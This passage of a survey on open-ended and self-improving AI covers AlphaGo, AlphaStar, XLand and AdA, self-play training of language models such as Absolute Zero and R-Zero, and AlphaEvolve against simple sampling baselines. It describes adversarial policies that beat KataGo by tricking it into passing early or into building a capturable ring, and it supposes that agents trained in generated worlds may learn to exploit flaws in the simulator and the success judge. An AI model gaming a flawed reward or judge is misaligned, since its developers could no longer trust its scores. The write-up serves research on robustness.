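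The network could keep learning from its search because the program played far better with search than without it. The final program was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, likewise describe a cycle in which better networks produce better games, which produce better networks. The program improved its training data this way, but not its search method or training rule, which stayed as people had written them.

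Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow. Its successive versions surprised expert players, who could improve by studying its games, but it could never discover anything outside Go. Go is also finite, so there is a best way to play it and improvement must eventually stop. AlphaGo's self-play needs a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner, and most problems that people would like AI to work on have neither.

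### AlphaStar's league

Cycling is harder to avoid in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. Its strategies beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. To deal with this, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

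An agent wastes time playing old opponents it always beats. The league therefore picks an opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favors the hardest opponents. If p is 2 and the agent beats three old opponents in 100%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays none of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 72% against the third.

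The league's three main agents, one for each of the game's races, had to beat everyone. Its nine exploiters looked for weaknesses. Three of these played only against the main agents, and the other six looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to a player's friends, who help by exposing flaws and don't need to beat everyone else. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official game server.

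Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with one map and one race. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of a version that played half its games against old opponents chosen by the rule above. But the plain version forgot more, with an average win rate of 46% against whichever past version was hardest to beat, compared with about 70% for the mixed version. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

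Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended on human games. It began by imitating them, and training penalised it for straying too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Human games supplied strategies that self-play was unlikely to find. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, so self-play tends to drop aircraft before the agent learns to use them well.

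### How to beat a superhuman Go program

AlphaStar played anonymously, so its human opponents had little chance to study it and look for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies.

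Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After they blocked that trick, a second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

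The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again, in a game where one might have expected it to disappear at high levels of skill. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one after giving it a nine-stone head start.

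KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the patched program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Attacker | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
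|---|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | Adversary that builds a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds most closely resemble Hillis's parasites. The final defender beat every adversary from earlier rounds, so it had not forgotten or cycled. But new adversaries found variants of the ring that it misjudged, although people find all the variants about equally easy to handle. Keeping old opponents protects an agent only against what those opponents can do. The defence helped somewhat, since the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions.

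Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a player has little reason to explore positions that its opponent misjudges in the same way. Their experiments don't separate this explanation from a more general weakness of neural networks. Separating the two would require a Go program of similar strength trained another way, perhaps in a league like AlphaStar's. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents in small poker and other games are also brittle when an adversary removes some of their moves. An ordinary opponent can't do that, so this is weaker evidence that self-play leaves a gap in training.

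*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to find situations that a trained policy handles badly, without training an adversary.

### XLand and an agent that learns within minutes

An agent trained only on Go never plays a different game, however strong its opponents become. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D environment that varies the game as well as the opponents. Each task combines a world (the terrain and objects), a game (the goals) and any other players.

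DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which presents the agent AdA. The new version adds rules about what objects do. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. If the goal is to reach a purple cube, the agent has to make one first. The environment can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent must experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs.

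XLand allows more than 10^40 tasks. The team sampled 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games in advance, which makes 25 billion combinations. This pool was fixed, unlike POET's obstacle courses, which evolved during the run.

During training, AdA got between one and six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts but the agent's memory did not, so the agent could use early attempts to work out the rules and later ones to score. At test time the network's weights stayed fixed, so AdA adapted only through that memory. In one test task, where combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end, AdA tried different pairs until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently. By its eighth attempt, it scored almost as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

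The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks sampled in the same way as the training tasks. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of them. On 30 further tasks designed by hand, AdA improved at least as quickly over repeated attempts as human players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of how quickly they improved is more reliable than the comparison of scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA's gains on held-out tasks were much broader than those of POET's specialists, but all the tasks were still inside XLand.

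An earlier agent also made a later one easier to train. When a new agent began by imitating a partly trained one of the same size, it ended up performing much better than the older agent, even when the older agent's training was counted toward the new one's total. People set up this handover, and the comparison covers only one generation.

### Choosing tasks by regret

Most tasks drawn at random from such a pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. One way to choose better tasks is by regret, which is the highest total reward achievable on a task minus the total the agent collects. PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret with a second agent, because the highest achievable total is usually unknown.

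Suppose an agent can practise reaching a platform by a ramp or reaching one that is sealed behind a wall.

| Task | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Second agent's return | True regret | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with a ramp | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Sealed platform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task generator rewarded only for making the agent fail would produce the sealed platform, where there is nothing to learn. PAIRED rewards its generator for the second agent's return minus the first agent's, so it produces the ramp. Here, that difference underestimates how far the first agent falls short of the best possible return, because the second agent isn't perfect either. If neither agent could climb the ramp yet, the difference would be zero, even though the task can be learned.

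Prioritised level replay needs no second agent. It estimates regret from signals such as how badly the agent mispredicted its own rewards. AdA's version keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. Sometimes the agent trains on a task from the archive, and sometimes the system tests a new random task, which replaces the lowest-ranked one in the archive if its estimate is higher. Tasks the agent has mastered drop out of the archive. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small edits to tasks in the archive and keeps the edited versions that have high estimated regret. This resembles POET, but ACCEL trains one general agent instead of a specialist for each course.

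AdA did much better with prioritised level replay than with random tasks. The chosen tasks also became more complex during training, although the method did not use complexity as a criterion for choosing them. When a task involves other players, they have to be chosen too, since an opponent may be easy to beat in one world and hard in another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a method that therefore selects worlds and opponents together.

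In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that the usual estimates of regret tracked the agent's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. In several environments where an attempt either succeeds or fails, they got better results by choosing tasks with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This value is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves and highest for tasks it solves half the time. AlphaStar's league had used the same formula to find well-matched opponents for agents that were losing too often.

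This score can also be high when there is nothing to learn. If the task is to guess the result of a coin toss, p stays at 50%, which gives the highest possible score. True regret would be zero, because no player can do better. Regret therefore still seems to be the right measure, but it is hard to estimate. AdA's results suggest that even a poor estimate can be much better than choosing tasks at random.

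### Why AdA levelled off, and worlds that a model generates

Better task selection can't add anything the task pool doesn't contain. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of its tasks and the size of its network. They expect that with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended.

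The AdA team's experiments support both reasons indirectly. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network benefited more from the larger pool. Larger networks did better overall, but how much better depended partly on the complexity of the tasks. The experiments measured scores on held-out tasks, not whether people watching the agent stopped being surprised, so Hughes and colleagues' claim of a levelling off is an interpretation of the results rather than a direct test of their definition.

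Overcoming the limit on network size mainly requires more computing. Richer tasks are harder to supply, because sampling more of XLand's 10^40 possibilities would still only rearrange the same objects and rules.

Hughes and colleagues proposed combining a learned world model with a model trained to judge success, to produce a continuing supply of tasks. A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, so it can act as a simulator without anyone writing its rules.

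Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can explore in real time, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. SIMA 2, announced that November, is an agent built on Google's Gemini model that follows instructions in 3D games. It did better than the first SIMA on tasks in games left out of its training. DeepMind also had it act in worlds newly generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 can practise on tasks that Gemini sets and scores, without human demonstrations.

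Success in unfamiliar games is evidence that an agent generalises, but it does not show that a steady supply of generated worlds would keep an agent improving for longer than XLand did. Generated worlds also stay consistent for only a few minutes, which is too short for long projects. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a generated world can have incorrect physics, and a model's judgement of whether the agent succeeded can be wrong. An agent that trains in such worlds for long enough may learn to exploit both kinds of error.

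## Language models that set and solve their own problems

Short programs and maths questions are easier to check than tasks in a generated 3D world, and in 2025 several groups trained language models on problems the models had written themselves. In these systems, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts each one several times. Reinforcement learning then rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of a useful difficulty, and the loop repeats. A single model can play both roles with different instructions, or two copies can train separately. As in POET and PAIRED, the difficulty adjusts to the learner, but here the learner has already been trained on a large amount of human writing.

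### Three questions about one program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver has to supply one of the three:

- *Deduction:* predict the output from the program and input.
- *Abduction:* find an input that makes the program give a certain output.
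- *Induction:* write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs.

Suppose a program adds the two smallest numbers in a list, so that 5, 1, 3 gives 4. In deduction, the correct answer is 4. In abduction, any list that gives 4 is correct, including 2, 2. In induction, the solver's program must also work on input-output pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

The Python interpreter evaluates both roles. It runs each proposed program to find the true output, and the system rejects programs that crash or give different outputs in two runs. The system also bans certain modules, including those for random numbers and for hashing, which scrambles an input so that it can't be recovered from the output. Valid problems go into an archive. For each new deduction or abduction problem, the proposer's prompt includes six earlier examples and an instruction to write something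 different.

### How hard should a problem be?

The solver attempts each new problem eight times. The proposer's reward is 0 if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. Otherwise, it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, to a problem solved once in eight attempts. However, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If the solver gets a problem right 2% of the time, it will usually fail all eight attempts, and the problem will earn nothing. On average, the reward is highest for problems with a true success rate of about 26%.

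*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model, a challenger that proposes problems and a solver that answers them. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match its most common answer. *ANCORA* (2026) includes 4p(1 − p) as another reward option, where p is the success rate. The table treats p as the success rate for all three rewards.

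| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | 4p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*SPICE* (2025) compared several rewards within the same system and got the best results from a reward based on the variance of the solver's answers. But Absolute Zero's formula is still in use. *More* (2026) applies it to code tasks, again with eight attempts.

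### When the majority is wrong

R-Zero has no interpreter to supply correct answers. Its challenger writes maths questions, and the solver's most common answer becomes the label for training.

Suppose six of the ten answers to a question are 12 and four are 15, and the correct answer is 15. The solver's real success rate is 0.4, but p is 0.6, so the challenger earns 0.8 and the solver trains towards the wrong answer. An ambiguous question can also split the answers evenly and earn the full reward, much as a coin toss gets the highest score under p(1 − p). R-Zero limits these problems by training only on questions where three to seven answers agree. Widely scattered answers often mean that the question is faulty.

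In each round, the challenger trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the questions that pass the filter. The main results are measured after three rounds.

### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on three coding and six maths benchmarks, none of which supplied training problems. Each score below is the mean of the coding average and the maths average.

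| Base model | Before | After Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Absolute Zero's 7B coder model gained 15.2 points in maths, although it trained only on code. Six extra correct answers on two small competition tests account for 3.3 of those points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this gain with that of six models trained on human-selected coding problems, which improved by only 0.65 points in maths on average. But four of those models started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in maths, close to the 39.1 that Absolute Zero's coder model reached. The other two started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so Absolute Zero still did much better from the same starting point.

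Whether Absolute Zero beats models trained on human data also depends on the starting model. Its coder version scored 50.4 overall, the best among the 7B models. The version trained from plain Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8, below the 48.6 of a rival trained from the same model on 57,000 selected problems.

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven maths benchmarks and three of general reasoning, and ran Absolute Zero on the same models.

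| Base model | Maths: base | Maths: Absolute Zero | Maths: R-Zero | General: base | General: Absolute Zero | General: R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

By these averages, the 4B model gained 7.4 points in maths and 4.8 in general reasoning, but the abstract gives 6.49 and 7.54. R-Zero's lead in maths is less surprising given that R-Zero trained on maths and Absolute Zero on code.

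If the proposer learns to write better problems, part of the system that produces improvements is improving. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer made little difference. Training only the solver raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 45.4, about four-fifths of the full gain. Using only deduction problems did more harm, reducing the final score to 43.3. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) drops challenger training. In R-Zero, training the challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the 4B model's maths gain but only a third of the 8B model's. A more direct test of whether the challenger improves would train one fresh copy of the solver on problems from the first-round challenger and another on problems from the third-round challenger.

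### After the third round

Every model Huang and colleagues trained with R-Zero improved at first and then declined, though larger models declined later. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4B model improved for three rounds before it declined, so its main results come from its peak. Over Absolute Zero's 500 training steps, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps on benchmarks that resembled its training problems, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

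The labels are one likely reason for the difference. Python's answers stay correct however hard the problems become, but R-Zero trains on the majority answer as if it were correct, and that answer is wrong more often as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

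Scores on the self-made problems are a poor way to monitor whether the solver is improving. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's score dropped sharply each time it received a new batch of harder questions. As with Hillis's parasites, the score depends on the current opponent, so it can fall even when the solver hasn't got worse. With majority labels, it can also rise simply because the solver agrees with itself more often.

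Loss of variety is the other suspected cause. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and penalises each one by its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions are near copies of one another, each loses 0.25 from its reward. Removing the penalty lowered the 4B model's maths average from 49.1 to 45.8, while removing the filter lowered it to 47.4. On general reasoning, removing the filter had the larger effect, lowering the score by 4.5 points compared with 2.4 for the penalty. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar penalty to stop batches from collapsing into one kind of task.

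Such a penalty is a weak form of novelty search. It compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can return to the same ideas in every round. It also compares wording, so the same equation could appear in ten different stories with little penalty. Absolute Zero does have an archive, and when Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer earlier examples, the final score fell from 46.8 to 43.8. They suggest that the examples increase diversity. These experiments measure accuracy, however, so they give only indirect evidence of how variety changes during a run.

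*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards the challenger when several variants of the solver disagree. This could expose a mistake that one variant makes consistently, but not a mistake they all share.

### New ability or more reliable answers?

"Zero data" describes only the self-play stage. The base models had already learned from a lot of human-written code and maths. Self-play may have taught them to solve new kinds of problems, or it may only have helped them reliably give answers they could already find occasionally.

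Researchers can test this by letting the base model try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises that success rate to 50%, the model scores much higher on a single attempt, but the problem is one the base model could already solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training seemed to make successful approaches more frequent but lose some rarer ones. Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' maths scores,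 but they are a less likely explanation in coding, where a program has to pass tests. Some of these researchers also worked on Absolute Zero.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model may improve even when its rewards don't depend on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on a standard maths benchmark rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about maths, but the training made the model more likely to write out its reasoning as Python code, which it already did sometimes and which was associated with higher accuracy. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

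This is a problem for self-play results because many of them use Qwen. Absolute Zero added 7 to 10 points to the 7B Qwen models but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B. R-Zero's maths gains were 5 to 7 points for Qwen and 2 to 3 for OctoThinker, which is derived from Llama. Weaker models may learn less from any method, so the pattern isn't conclusive. A useful control would be to train the same base model on the same self-made problems with random rewards.

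Some of R-Zero's own results also suggest that training mainly helped models use knowledge they already had. OctoThinker-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects such as law and biology, rose from 20.2% to 40.9% after training on maths questions. With an untrained challenger, it rose to 41.5%. Maths questions can't have taught the model much law, but they may have taught it to reason for longer or to finish with a clear answer.

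The best evidence for new ability comes from longer training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied problems with automatically checkable answers. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The model didn't create the problems itself, so this is evidence about reinforcement learning rather than about the proposer. AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer case of new ability, because random play would not have reached its level in any realistic number of games.

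Reinforcement learning can add ability, but Absolute Zero and R-Zero probably added little. Plain Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.8 with Absolute Zero, while the developer's instruction-tuned version already scored 46.7. R-Zero's labels also limit how much it can improve, because training on a majority vote mainly teaches the solver to give in one attempt the answer it would have chosen by voting over ten. A later round can improve on that only if the trained solver's votes are also more accurate, but the labels became less accurate with each round.

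### What keeps longer runs going

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving for at least ten rounds. In the paper's tests, R-Zero and a newer rival, G-Zero, started to decline after two rounds. J-Zero replaces the majority vote with a third model, a judge that scores the solver's answers and trains alongside the solver. The method also works on tasks without a single correct answer.

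J-Zero trains its judge on pairs of answers where one is probably better because of how the system produced it. Training it on its own scores instead could make it more confident in its mistakes. The judge learns to rank the solver's answer above the challenger's, since only the solver trains at answering, and to rank an answer assembled from easier subtasks above the solver's direct attempt. Neither ranking is guaranteed to be correct. For example, the challenger and solver start out equally good, so at first the solver's answer is better only about half the time.

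J-Zero beat the earlier methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on other tasks. Its judge began as an existing model already trained to rank answers, so the system used outside information despite the "zero data" label. Updating the judge also seems to have mattered, because a version with a frozen judge did worse. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that interpret images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. These results are encouraging, but five or ten rounds is a short run compared with the roughly 20,000 iterations that the original version of POET took to stall.

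Other systems bring in new material. SPICE's challenger writes questions from documents that the solver cannot see, so the correct answers don't depend on the solver's own outputs. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a search tool supplies outside information. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so an unanswerable question would get the highest reward unless another check removed it. *Agent0* adds tools because earlier loops were typically limited by what the model could already do.

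Chu and colleagues object that a system that draws on outside documents remains tied to them. That's true, but a closed loop is tied to what its base model learned from earlier documents, and outside documents at least add to that.

Formal mathematics offers strict checking and an endless supply of possible problems. Zhao and colleagues cite Minimo, a 2024 system in which one agent proposes conjectures and another learns to prove them. A proof checker can reject every invalid proof, but it doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving.

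Real code repositories supply more realistic problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model planted bugs in existing software and learned to repair them. The model has 32 billion parameters, making it the largest among these systems, and it gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

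The form of the feedback can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a language model turns written planning problems into equations, and conventional optimisation software checks them. The full system averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks. When the feedback was only right or wrong, it averaged 68.0%, slightly below the 69.1% it reached without training the solver.

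## AlphaEvolve and the tests of whether evolution adds anything to sampling

Self-play systems such as Absolute Zero train the language model. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses it to edit programs in an evolutionary search, replacing the random changes that Tierra relied on. But a good enough model might write an equally good program if one asked it many times and kept the best answer, in which case the evolutionary search would add nothing.

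### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023. It prompted a language model to improve a short Python function, ran the result, and kept functions that scored well. One target was the cap set problem, which involves finding the largest set of points with no three in a line on a grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

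Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended this from functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds. FunSearch used millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from stronger ones. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
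2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt with instructions for changing the parent.
3. A language model replies with edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

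The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, and from island models. In an island model, several sub-populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, so one early success can't take over all of them.

In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The evaluator checked that no circle overlapped another or crossed the edge, then returned the sum. For many such problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved a program that searches for the answer, instead of evolving the answer directly. Each program received the best answer so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialised in small adjustments.

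### The mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. Strassen's 1969 method takes 7 instead of 8 for 2 × 2 matrices, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices, where the savings multiply. AlphaEvolve found its method by improving a standard search algorithm through 15 mutations. It also beat the best known method for 13 other sizes of matrix.

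On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These gains vary a lot in size. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592. On a problem of Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each reduced version on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Every removal made the results worse. One version had no evolution and gave the language model the same starting program every time. This is close to independent sampling, so its worse results are direct evidence that building on earlier programs helped on these two problems. They don't show that the database helped, because a much simpler method could also build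 on earlier programs. Stronger language models also gave better results.

### Savings at Google and the loop back to Gemini

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also improved the rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the kernels, the low-level routines that do the multiplications, 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

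AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the system helped to train its own successor. The effect is small, since a training run of 100 days would take 99. Ten generations of equal savings would cut this to about 90 days, but the savings would probably shrink as the easy ones ran out. Speeding up training in this way also doesn't make the resulting model better at writing programs. The results with stronger models suggest that AlphaEvolve improves when Gemini does, but most of Gemini's improvement came from other work.

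Google DeepMind's May announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists many later uses of the system. Google now regularly uses it to design its next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months. It cut extra writes in Google's Spanner database by 20% and errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Mathematicians including Terence Tao have used it to help solve some of Erdős's problems. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) that Google later updated.

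These are Google's own figures, and they compare AlphaEvolve with earlier solutions, not with a simpler search that used the same model and budget. If sampling would have found the same discoveries, they would still be useful, but they would not be evidence that evolution adds anything to sampling.

### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made that comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin of Sakana AI designed to need few samples and released in 2025. ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive, rejects proposals that are too similar to existing programs, and learns which of several language models to use.

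They compared it with two simple methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling has the model write programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs with their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully. After ten batches, it starts again from scratch.

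Each of the three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert advice, with a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The arrows in the table show whether a higher or lower number is better.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (↓) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
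| Second autocorrelation inequality (↑) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (↓) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (↓) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (↑) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (↓) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
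| Heilbronn triangles (↑) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (↑) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (↑) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three, but it already contains part of evolution, since its later programs build on earlier ones. It has no archive and doesn't choose parents by score, although the model is given the scores and may favour the better programs. So the results mainly cast doubt on elaborate methods for choosing parents, and less on the idea of building on earlier work.

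The test's main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 per problem. A single run can easily be lucky or unlucky. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on circle packing with the plain prompt, only one run found the best packing ShinkaEvolve was known to reach. But they don't seem to have handicapped it, since they tuned some of its settings because the defaults weren't competitive, and Lange helped them with the runs.

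The comparison with AlphaEvolve is even looser. AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record on all nine problems, while ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each did so on only four. But AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert advice, so the table doesn't show how much its evolutionary search contributed.

Results in two other areas were similar. On ten programming contest problems with no known perfect solution, each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. The simple methods needed an extra step to fix errors in these competitions, because first attempts almost never ran. The programs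 are long and have to work with messy data, which may explain why seeing earlier attempts helps more.

### A better formulation and a better prompt

How people set up the search also affects the result. The uncertainty inequality limits how narrowly a function and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a mix of frequencies, can both be concentrated. In the usual formulation, a program looks for a good function by adjusting the coefficients of four fixed polynomials. AlphaEvolve used this formulation to improve the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, as did all the methods in the $20 test.

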